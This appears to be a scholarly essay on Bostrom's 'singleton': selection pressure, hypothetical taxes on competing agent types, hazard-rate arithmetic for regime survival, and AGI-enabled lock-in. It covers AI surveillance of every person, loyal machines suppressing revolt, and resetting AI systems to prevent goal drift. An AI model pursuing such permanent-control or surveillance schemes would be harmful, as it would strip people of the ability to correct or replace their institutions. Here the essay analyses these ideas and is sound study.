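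*Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

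Many countries today keep rules that make them less competitive, which may seem to be evidence against such pressure. Assadi replies that technology may have been changing too fast for selection to eliminate these rules. If technology levels off, selection will have more time to do so.

### Preventing unwanted types from arising

A society could try to prevent mindless or joyless types from appearing. Bostrom thinks error correction could deal with random copying mistakes, but new types can arise in other ways. Combining two harmless modules or adding a new mental ability may have unexpected effects. A person may also grow up to care only about expansion, or pick up the idea from somebody else. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban individual experimentation and enhancement, along with any social reorganization. Bostrom calls the result "fossilized" and undesirable in itself.

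Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up all leisure if that helped them multiply. Even with no new mutations, their copies would come to dominate, and Bostrom sees no way of removing such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. He keeps prevention only as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

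### Changing what pays

The alternative is to let such types arise but change the fitness function so that they do not take over. Societies already change it unintentionally, because their laws and customs affect who prospers and who has children. Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing mental functions but thinks it would be wasteful, since outsourcing is often the best way to do a task. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize the types of mind that people value. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the largest gains.

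The singleton would have to restrain only those mindless agents that reduced the resources left for conscious, flourishing beings. Many others would be harmless, and some would be useful, such as robots that owned property and increased the total wealth available to everyone.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value such beings could simply pay for them without a government's help. First, powerful competitors might steal from these beings, either openly or by influencing legislation. Second, the beings might gradually change their own preferences, or have offspring with different ones. Third, their survival is a public good. A million people may all want happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution will make almost no difference, and so spends the money on something else.

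### An illustrative example

Some invented numbers show how the tax would work. Suppose that valued types grow 2% a year because they spend some of their resources on enjoyment, while pure competitors reinvest everything and grow 5%. They start at 99 to 1. After t years, the ratio of valued types to competitors is:

99 × (1.02 / 1.05)ᵗ

The two groups become equal in size after about 159 years, when this ratio reaches 1. By then the valued types are about 23 times as numerous as they were at the start, so they are losing only in the sense that their share is shrinking. Bostrom distinguishes this from extinction but regards it as a disaster too, because the competitors use up resources that could have supported better lives.

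A tax that takes 60% of the competitors' growth leaves them with 2% a year, the same as the valued types, and the shares stop changing. The replicator equation, which Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applies to the spread of values, gives the general rule:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A group's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. The tax makes every group grow at the average rate, so shares stay as they were when the tax began. If the singleton introduced the tax at the start, the ratio would stay at 99 to 1, but if it waited 159 years, the ratio would stay at about 1 to 1.

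Now suppose there are two regions of equal size, each with the same 99 to 1 mixture, and only one levies the tax.

| Years | Competitors' share of the untaxed region | Size of the untaxed region compared with the taxed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Equal |
| 100 | 15% | 1.2 times |
| 159 | 50% | 2 times |
| 200 | 77% | 4 times |
| 300 | 98% | 61 times |

The taxed region grows 2% a year forever, while its neighbor's growth rate rises from about 2% towards 5% as competitors make up more of its population. With competitors at 1% of the population, giving the tax revenue to the valued types would raise the region's growth to only about 2.03%.

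The last column of the table essentially shows Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can control evolution. A local power can change which types do well inside its borders, but selection then acts on the local powers themselves and favors those that care only about growth. The region with the tax will become insignificant, lose its territory or repeal the tax. It might repeal the tax long before it is in any danger, because its leaders can make the same calculation. A singleton's tax also slows growth, but no outside rival can take advantage of this.

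### Whether only a singleton would do

Assadi thinks a world government is one of three things that could stop this process. Another is strong coordination among many powers, which might all agree to levy the tax. Bostrom would presumably reply, as he does about arms treaties, that anything able to enforce the agreement on a major power would in effect be a singleton.

Assadi's remaining possibility, a strong advantage for defenders, is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's argument. If defense is easy enough, the taxed region can remain independent even though its neighbor is 61 times as large. But it will have only a small share of the total, and if there is unclaimed territory, such as empty star systems, its faster neighbor will probably claim it first. Whether "only a singleton" is true therefore depends on the aim, since good defenses might be enough to keep some happy beings in existence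 forever, but not to keep most of the universe's resources under their control.

Even if only singletons can control evolution, some may be unable to. A world government might win every war but not know how to measure the growth of mindless software, or be too corrupt to tax it. No other agency could overrule this government, but it would have no protection against gradual changes in its own population.

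### Why steering does not make a singleton permanent

Bostrom develops the idea of a lasting singleton from a discussion of war. He imagines a general struggle for resources among advanced agents, some of which can use mind scanning and control over their own motives to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Some of the valued types might bargain their way onto the winning side. Since no member could ever change sides, their safety might then be guaranteed forever. Bostrom observes that the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, and that creating one without first fighting the war would be safer and use fewer resources.

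This alliance is permanent because nobody can break its members' commitments. A singleton that began with a treaty or a vote might have no such commitments. Right after this passage, Bostrom gives conditions for assured stability, which a singleton could fail to meet. One of them is that no internal challenge to the constitution can arise.

The internal challenge Bostrom has in mind here may be very slow. Suppose a democratic world republic mistakenly sets the tax at 50% instead of 60%. Competitors then grow 2.5% a year, half a percentage point faster than the valued types, and reach parity after about 940 years. If they have one vote each, they can lawfully repeal the tax soon afterwards. Nobody has rebelled, and the republic has been in full control the whole time. It may remain a singleton after the repeal, with the competitors in charge.

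Somebody must also be able to raise the tax rate later. Suppose a new technology raises the competitors' growth from 5% to 8%. The 60% tax now leaves them with 3.2%, and they reach parity in about 393 years. But an agency that can raise the rate can generally lower it too, and one with enough power to protect the constitution may be able to rewrite it. A singleton might fail if it could not change its rules when circumstances changed, but the power to change them might also let it abandon its original purpose.

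Repealing the tax restarts the decline. If the singleton keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 for a thousand years and then stops, the groups reach parity 159 years later, the same time it would have taken with no tax at all. A harsher tax has a small lasting benefit. Taking 80% of the competitors' growth for a century raises the ratio to about 265 to 1, which adds only 34 years to the time the groups take to reach parity after the tax ends.

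By the same arithmetic, a brief lapse is easy to repair. Ten years without any tax would take the ratio from 99 to 1 down to about 74 to 1, and around thirty years of the 80% tax would restore it. But the government must still want to restore it, and Assadi warns that competition can change what decision-makers value. After a long enough lapse, the singleton could still bring back the tax, but the people in charge may no longer want to, either because they benefit from its absence or because they no longer see why anyone wanted it.

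### A fixed constitution and a changing society

Bostrom wants the singleton's constitution to be stable, but he doesn't want to stop the society under it from changing. He writes that a singleton "need not prohibit novelty and experimentation", because it could intervene later to protect its constitution if a development turned out to be malignant.

A society can change greatly under a permanent constitution, or stay much the same while its constitution is replaced. A world republic might keep one basic law for a million years, requiring that conscious beings always control at least half of all resources, while its languages, religions, economy and even its citizens' bodies changed beyond recognition. In a world dictatorship, coups might replace the constitution every thirty years while most people went on farming as their grandparents had.

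The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic about escaping selection. In *On Evolved Values*, he writes that the only way out he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks this would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens, and would risk slow decay in a changing universe. The risk of decay seems greatest if the government tries to preserve everything. Bostrom's singleton would allow most change, so it could replace an outdated industry or a failing school system as any country does now. It would still be vulnerable if its basic law became harmful and nobody could amend it.

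Permission to experiment also depends on the singleton being able to intervene in time. When competitors grow 5% a year, it has decades to notice the problem. But if they are uploads that double in number every day and have plenty of spare computers to run on, they would go from one for every 99 valued beings to equal numbers in under a week. A singleton facing this threat might have to restrict experiments in advance, or at least control access to computers. Bostrom mentions other safeguards, such as building a desire to obey the basic laws into all space colonists, so that the chance of defection falls towards zero, and giving trusted overseers the authority to reverse changes that individuals make to themselves.

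### A singleton that could only check evolution

In the 2014 online discussion that KatjaGrace led, a member named diegocaleiro proposed a much weaker kind of singleton. He disputed the idea that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought the concept's original purpose was to stop evolutionary selection pressures, and that this required far less power. A singleton could deal only with abrupt changes in evolution and still prevent maximally efficient clans from taking over. That would protect playful display, and perhaps happiness and consciousness.

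Paul Christiano, who later became known for his research on AI safety, replied as paulfchristiano that such a singleton "would not be very important". He added that he was not even sure what it would mean.

Christiano did not explain this last remark, but the proposal has a problem. Suppose the specialist taxes a fast-growing clan, and the clan refuses to pay and raises an army. If the specialist can defeat the army, it could presumably force the clan to do other things as well, so its power would not be limited to controlling evolution. Otherwise, the clan will keep its money and go on growing. An agency that could control evolution and nothing else would also fail the definition in Bostrom's 2005–06 note, since it could not prevent other threats to its supremacy or control the allocation of territory.

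A singleton with great power that it seldom uses is easier to make sense of. Another member, Sebastian_Hagen, said in the same thread that a singleton is an entity that "has attained and keeps ultimate power in society", and that how much it uses this power is a separate matter. As an example, he described a machine that let human development continue normally except when it had to block an existential catastrophe. A member called TRIZ-Ingenieur asked whether people would accept such a machine waging war on a secret project to build a hostile rival. Sebastian_Hagen answered that it could sabotage the project or contain the resulting machine without attacking any humans. Even this mild policy requires the ability to interfere with computers anywhere in the world. (The word "keeps" might suggest that a singleton has to last, but it could also mean only that the entity has not lost its power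 yet.)

### Christiano's objection to the premise

Christiano's main disagreement with diegocaleiro was about evolution. He linked to his own view of the subject, which TRIZ-Ingenieur's reply identifies as his essay from the year before, *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013). The essay argues that natural selection does not favor selfish agents over altruistic ones if the agents can plan far ahead. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy straight away, the second will take most of the universe. An altruist who cares about the long run will foresee this, so it will gather resources too, or join with others to stop the second agent's expansion, and use the resources to make people happy later.

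Christiano argues that selection should therefore favor patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the distant future may have more children in order to influence it. He gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals, including humans, mostly follow short-term drives and rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They also can't pass on their values reliably. Charitable foundations can't either, because they must keep hiring new staff, whose values gradually pull them back towards those of the general population. Machines that could plan ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither limitation.

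In the example, the valued types grow more slowly only because they spend some of their resources on enjoyment now. If they postponed that enjoyment, they could also grow 5% a year, and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1 without a tax or any government.

This works best for things that can wait. An upload can put off a holiday for a century, but in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, its consciousness may be what makes it uncompetitive. It would have to give up being conscious and trust its unconscious successors to restore consciousness later. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked why anyone should expect goal-preserving systems to survive among competitors that plan less far ahead. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. The commenter then explained that the goal-preserving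 systems humans can build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive as a singleton. Christiano did concede that values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, but put the probability at more than 50% rather than at 90%.

Patient agents may also want terrible things. Crawford accepts, for the sake of argument, that people who care about the long term will gain influence, but points out that they include religious and political fanatics. In one of his models, people with good long-term values start as 1% of the population and have a propagation rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for people who care only about the short term. Fanatics start as 0.2% but have a rate of 1.8. The first group rises to just over 20% of the population and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.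 Crawford finds it implausible that fanatics would always spread faster, but equally implausible that no fanatical group ever would.

How long a singleton would be needed depends partly on who is right in this dispute. If Christiano is right, the valued types might eventually become patient enough to compete on equal terms, and the singleton could repeal its tax, or even dissolve itself, without restarting the decline. Judging by Crawford's model, this would be safe only if no other patient group had both worse values and faster growth.

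## What could keep a singleton in power, and what could end it

People might need a singleton to hold back natural selection for millions of years, far longer than any government has lasted. The definition doesn't settle whether a singleton could last that long. That depends on what ends regimes, how often each cause occurs, and how many of these causes a singleton would avoid.

### The arithmetic of survival

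A regime's hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving until time T is:

exp(−hT)

A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about 0.07%, and for a million years, about 7 in 10 million.

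The risks from separate causes of collapse add up. A regime that each year faces a 0.6% chance of foreign conquest, a 0.3% chance of rebellion and a 0.1% chance of ending in some other way has a total yearly risk of 1% and a half-life of 69 years. Removing the threat of conquest raises the half-life to 173 years, and removing rebellion as well raises it to 693. The remaining 0.1% risk still rules out survival for anything like a million years. A singleton that lasted that long would have to be safe even from dangers that no past regime survived long enough to face.

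Nobody knows what hazard rate (the chance of ending in a given year) a future singleton would face, and this uncertainty makes a very long life more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is only 0.001%. The average is about 0.9%, and a regime with exactly that rate would have one chance in about 8,000 of lasting a thousand years. But the actual chance is nearly 10%, because a regime with the lower rate would almost certainly survive. The short lives of past governments are therefore weak evidence against a lasting singleton if new technology might make much more durable regimes possible.

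### Life without rivals

A singleton starts without the independent rivals that ended many earlier regimes. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives several examples. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also force a change without a war. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

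Foreign countries can also weaken a regime just by being better places to live. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. In the 2005–06 note, Bostrom makes the general point that a bad singleton would face no such example from abroad. Its subjects might still know about the world before the singleton, though, so its rulers would have to worry about history books.

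The absence of other countries would also hurt the rulers in some ways. Emigration deprives a regime of some of its most useful people, but it also removes some of its most determined opponents. Under a world government, those opponents would have to stay and might organize. A foreign enemy also gives people a reason to put up with their government, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers would probably still gain overall, since invasion has destroyed so many regimes, but the gain is smaller than one would expect from counting past invasions.

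### Surveillance and mind control

Bostrom's remark that a singleton might be perpetually stable depends on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. If the police have a 5% chance of catching each member of a conspiracy before it acts, and one arrest is enough to expose it, a plot of a hundred people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has a 60% chance. Better surveillance would therefore make mass uprisings much harder to organize, but would do less against a few generals who can seize power by themselves, especially if some of them run the surveillance.

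Mind control could prevent people from wanting to rebel. In a forum discussion titled *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant asked for any plausible account of how such a state could oppress humans for more than a hundred generations (roughly 2,500 years). Someone replied that a totalitarian world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile, that this docility might sustain itself, and that surveillance and mind-reading might make revolt very difficult.

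This is a possible mechanism, but the rulers would have to decide whether to alter themselves too. If they did not, ambitious people would remain at the top, where a small plot has the best chance of succeeding. If they did, everyone might be too docile to seize power, but perhaps also too docile to point out that a policy was failing, and an uncorrected mistake could then destroy the society.

### When the ruler dies

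Totalitarian regimes have more often changed than ended when their leaders died. In a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy.

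*AGI and Lock-in* reports that Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. If he is right, a ruler who never aged would remove a major threat to a regime's aims. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

These findings are compatible. Sandberg's figure concerns how long dictators rule, and most of them presumably lose power before old age can kill them. If a dictator faces a 10% chance each year of being ousted and a 2% chance of dying of old age, the average reign is a little over eight years. Eliminating death from old age raises it only to ten. Caplan is writing about dictators who do die in office, and their deaths can transform a government's policy while leaving the same party in power.

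For a singleton, too, succession threatens its aims more than its supremacy, unless the successors fight for control and divide the world between them.

### Caplan's 5%

Caplan estimates, given all the information he has, an unconditional probability of 5% that totalitarian rule over the whole world will begin within the next thousand years and then last "for a thousand years or more". He admits that this estimate involves guesswork. He quotes the passage in a later post on Econlib (2008).

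The estimate combines the chance that such a government will emerge with the chance that it will then last. If it were certain to emerge, its chance of surviving a thousand years would be 5%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year. If it had only a 10% chance of emerging, its chance of surviving that long would have to be 50%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.07% a year.

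Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. A regime with that average lifetime would have a hazard rate of about 1.35% a year and one chance in about 740,000 of lasting a thousand years. Caplan's figure therefore makes sense only if a world totalitarian government would have at least a reasonable chance of being much more secure than the Soviet one. It might be more secure because it would have better technology and no richer, happier neighbors. But nobody has observed a totalitarian regime without neighbors, so there is no direct evidence of how much difference their absence would make.

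The 5% figure leaves out world republics, shared moral codes and friendly machines, so it doesn't estimate how long singletons in general would last. Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he regards as the greater threat.

### Institutions run by machines

Human regimes depend on people who grow old, change their minds and disobey orders. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what an institution could do without them. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Its argument is about what would be feasible, not what people will probably choose to do.

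1. With AGI, an institution can store a detailed specification of its values and preserve it without loss.
2. It can build AI systems that competently pursue those values, and it can keep their aims from drifting.
3. Suppose that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that its values lead it to maintain this.
4. Then neither natural disasters nor opponents on Earth can remove it.
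5. It can therefore last for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The third step assumes something close to a singleton, so the argument does not conclude from dominance alone that a singleton would last. A world dictatorship run by human officials would satisfy that step, but the other steps give little reason to expect it to last.

The first step relies on digital error correction. If a computer keeps several copies of a file, random damage is unlikely to change most of them in the same way. When each copy of a given digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in different places also protects against earthquakes and fires. The stored information could include whole minds, so an institution could wake up a preserved mind and ask what it thinks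 about a new technology, which nobody can do with the writers of the Bible.

For the second step, the institution first has to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would need only human-level systems, and because it could ban competing ones, its own could be slow and expensive. It might also be enough for the systems' values to roughly match those of the institution's founders.

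Even a well-designed system may change as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For important decisions, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, brief each differently and let them discuss the answer. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some philosophical argument kept changing the systems' aims, a cautious institution could forbid them to think about it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress.

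### Disasters and rebels

Natural disasters would be a serious obstacle for a singleton that depended on humans. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, the chance of getting through a million years is only about 37%, even if nothing else goes wrong. But asteroids and supervolcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and machines could keep running on nuclear power until it cleared. Machines would also be unaffected by human diseases.

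Having machines do every essential job would partly protect the institution against rebels, because there would be no human soldiers to mutiny or officials to strike. The institution could also assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. When *AGI and Lock-in* was written, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world economic output. A hundredfold fall in the price would reduce this to $7 trillion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite historical falls in computing prices of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

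They doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength or leaving to settle space that the institution did not control.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that would be possible even with complete stagnation. Over billions of years, the institution would have to leave Earth, because the aging Sun will make it uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They name three limits: aliens, who could be stronger at first contact, the eventual end of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.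 They expect first contact to be billions of years away.

Holden Karnofsky has written about how AI might make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he conceded that his discussion of billion-year stability was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to support it, though he linked to some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, especially about copying and disasters.

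Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say themselves that the part about drift is less secure. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they also have no argument that excludes every possible source of change. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from all the sources nobody has thought of would have to be less than 7 in 10 million per year. It is hard to see how anyone could establish this in advance. Testing thousands of copies could reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand years of operation, but not one that appears only after a single copy has been running for ten thousand years. Frequent resets would help with the second kind, since no copy would run for that long.

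### Whether defection could become impossible

In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom considers how a singleton that settles space could enforce its laws across enormous distances for millions of years without falling apart. He proposes building obedience to the basic laws into every colonizer and requiring that any offspring share it. The checks on each new generation would improve with technology, until the probability of defection "asymptotically approaches zero".

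A probability that approaches zero is not enough to make a singleton last forever. Let pₙ be the probability that a defection ends the singleton in generation n, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving N generations is:

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) … (1 − p_N)

The chances can approach zero in different ways. If pₙ = 1/(n+1), the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 1/(N+1). If pₙ = 1/(n+1)², the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the product is (N+2)/(2(N+1)).

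| Generations | Chance of survival if pₙ = 1/(n+1) | Chance of survival if pₙ = 1/(n+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The first singleton is certain to fall eventually, although each generation is safer than the one before. The second has an even chance of lasting forever. This is because the first singleton's risks, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grow without limit when added up, while the second's, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, never total more than about 0.64. In general, if no pₙ equals 1, a singleton has some chance of lasting forever exactly when its pₙ have a finite sum. Bostrom's wording allows both singletons that are certain to fall and singletons that might last forever.

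The requirement is stricter if the singleton is growing. Suppose the number of colonies doubles every generation and each colony in generation n defects with probability 1/(n+1)². By the twentieth generation there are about a million colonies, and about 2,400 of them are expected to defect. The expected total number of defections can stay finite only if the chance per colony falls faster than the number of colonies rises. If the first generation has two colonies, each with a one-quarter chance of defecting, and that chance falls to a quarter of its previous value every generation, the chance that no colony ever defects is about one third.

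Error correction could achieve that kind of fall for copying mistakes, because each extra copy or check divides the remaining error by some factor. But colonists might also defect for other reasons. Earlier in the paper, Bostrom doubts that even an advanced civilization could predict all the effects of growth, learning and enhancement on its members. A colonist could leave home as a perfect copy and change its mind ten thousand years later. Error correction also works only when mistakes are mostly independent, and identical colonists would share any hidden flaw, so when one defected, thousands might do the same.

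A singleton could survive a single colony's defection if loyal neighbors can retake the colony. Bostrom suggests that it could also delay large-scale colonization until its control technology was good enough. Another option, described by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is to settle only a few nearby solar systems, where messages would take just a few years. They think that even widely scattered colonies could keep the same values and settle their differences by rules fixed in advance, though colonies too far apart to affect one another might not form one singleton.

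The same mathematics applies to a singleton that stays in one place and improves its security over time. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could first aim to last a few decades and use that time to prepare for a few centuries. If its chance of falling is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that, its chance of lasting forever is about 65%. More than half of the total risk falls in the first century, so a singleton might be quite fragile at first even if it would later be nearly indestructible.

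Literal permanence still requires that no danger has a fixed minimum probability per year. If there is always a one-in-a-billion chance per year that stronger aliens arrive, the yearly risks add up without limit and the singleton will eventually end. But it would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years, which for most purposes is hardly different from lasting forever.

### Secession and unforeseen technology

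A singleton could break up long before it had any colonies. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, discusses secession as a problem for a world state whose main purpose is to prevent nuclear war. If a large region wanted to leave, letting it go would create an independent power that could build nuclear weapons, while fighting it might start the war that the state exists to prevent. The threat of secession would be most serious if regional governments kept their own armies, which they might demand as a condition of joining.

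Replacing human officials with machines would remove some of these factors but might create others. If AI systems in different places interpreted the institution's values separately, their interpretations could diverge and lead to conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests preventing this with a central authority on interpretation. Because that authority would be a single point of failure, the paper then proposes several authorities that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on them.

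New technology could also end a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it implausible that any invention would let a powerless group defeat a dominant institution that could produce unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. This seems right for most inventions, because the institution could usually copy them. Their main doubt concerns cybersecurity, since a single hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralized world but not in a divided one. An institution might also depend on an older type of AI whose aims were more stable, and would then be in danger if somebody developed a better type.

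A singleton could respond by stopping technological progress. This may be the safest policy for the next million years but fatal over the next two billion, because a singleton that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth and would be less prepared for aliens.

### Kant and Wendt on a world state

Immanuel Kant thought that size itself would destroy a world government. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that laws lose their force as a government's territory expands. If one power absorbed all the others, the resulting universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally decay into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though he thought they would be in a condition of war unless a federation restrained them.

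If Kant is right, the hazard rate rises with size, and a government of the whole world would be the least stable. The argument was stronger in 1795, when an order could take months to reach a distant province. An order can now reach any point on Earth in less than a second, and China already governs nearly a fifth of the world's population. But long delays would return if the government expanded to other stars. It would have to wait at least eight years for an answer from the nearest one, and better technology is unlikely to shorten that.

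The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. By a world state he means a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, and he guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years. He attributes this to what he calls the struggle for recognition, in which individuals and groups try to make others accept them as equals with rights. As weapons become more destructive, denying others recognition becomes more dangerous. States that began as enemies first accept one another's sovereignty, then give up war, and then promise to defend one another. Wendt argues that even this arrangement is unstable, because any state could still leave and rearm, and that only a world state can make recognition enforceable.

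Wendt distinguishes this outcome from an empire. A conqueror could unite the world by force, and its subjects might regard its rule as legitimate for a while. But if it did not recognize them as equals, they would eventually try to break away. A world state could prevent secession, which gives it an advantage over any system of independent states. Wendt doesn't think this is enough to hold it together, because existing states have sometimes broken up despite using force against separatists.

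Wendt considers three things that might undermine a world state from within. One is despotism, which Kant feared. Wendt accepts that citizens would have little influence on so large a government, but large democracies already have this problem and people do not consider them unstable because of it. He adds that independent states can kill foreigners without answering to them, which is arguably also a kind of despotism.

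Another is nationalism, which broke up the colonial empires and created many new states. Wendt counts this in favor of his theory. In 1945, most of the world's people lived in empires that did not recognize them as full subjects, and they fought for recognition. Once they have their own states, they can join a larger union by consent, which should make that union more stable.

The last objection is that a world state would have no foreigners to define itself against. Wendt answers that it could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany partly does against the Nazi state. But this might become harder over time. Germans who lived through the Nazi period could tell their children about it, while the citizens of a ten-thousand-year-old world state would know about war between nations only from very old records.

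Wendt argues that nothing inside a world state would necessarily make it collapse, not that it would last forever. Outside shocks could still destroy it. His argument is compatible with a 1% chance each year that a world state ends, and at that rate most would be gone within a century. His theory might predict that a new one would then form, since the same struggle would begin again.

In a reply to Wendt, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) rejects the claim that a world state is inevitable. According to the abstract, Wendt's argument both neglects human agency and relies on it. By concentrating on inevitability, Wendt draws attention away from the choices and conditions that could make a world state possible. The same objection applies to a world state's survival. If people have to choose to create one, they may also have to keep choosing to maintain it.

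Wendt would expect the subjects of an oppressive singleton to go on demanding recognition until it granted this or fell. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with loyal machines could suppress any revolt for millions of years. The disagreement is mainly about whether rulers need the people they rule. The colonial empires needed local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating. Wendt also expects weak states and groups to acquire more destructive weapons, so that great powers can no longer safely ignore them. If machines did all the essential work and controlled all the weapons, people would still have a reason to rebel but might be unable to.

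## Whether a singleton could be designed to be undone

If loyal machines could suppress every revolt, people who wanted a way out of a singleton would have to arrange it beforehand. The arrangement would have to bind an agency that nobody else can overrule. Suppose a world parliament passes a law in 2100 that says it will dissolve in 2200 and that no later parliament may repeal the law. In 2199, the parliament votes to repeal it anyway. Whether the repeal is valid depends on whether a supreme authority can limit itself, a question philosophers were discussing decades before Bostrom wrote about singletons.

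### Continuing and self-embracing power

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart takes up the question in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the British Parliament as his example. Older writers thought that there had to be a legislature free at every moment from all legal limits, including those in its own earlier laws. Hart calls this arrangement continuing omnipotence. Parliament always has the same powers, so no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its laws. Hart replies to the older writers that logic does not require such a legislature.

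Under the alternative, self-embracing omnipotence, Parliament could also limit its successors irrevocably, but it could use this power only once. Hart compares this to a God who could destroy his own powers, and continuing omnipotence to a God who could never reduce them. Which kind a real parliament has is an empirical question, because it depends on the rule courts accept when deciding what counts as law, and British courts accept continuing omnipotence.

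The philosopher J. L. Mackie described the underlying puzzle in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), where he asked whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot then control. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it has made them, and if it can't, there is already something it cannot do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Paradox of the Stone, after the question whether such a being could create a stone too heavy for it to lift. Mackie noticed the same puzzle in law, and asked whether Parliament could forbid all future parliaments to socialize banking or to repeal that ban.

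His solution separates two kinds of law. First-order laws govern people and bodies other than the legislature, and second-order laws govern the legislature itself. Two claims then turn out to be incompatible:

- The present parliament has unlimited authority to make second-order laws.
- Every parliament, at every time, has unlimited authority to make first-order laws.

If the present parliament can make any second-order law, it can take away later parliaments' authority to make first-order laws. Mackie concludes that no continuing institution can be sovereign in a sense that includes both kinds of authority.

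### Applying the distinction to a singleton

Hart and Mackie wrote about gods and parliaments, so applying their ideas to singletons goes beyond anything they claimed.

A singleton with continuing power cannot make any arrangement irrevocable for itself, so it cannot guarantee either that it will dissolve in a century or that it never will. In the world parliament example, the repeal of 2199 would be valid.

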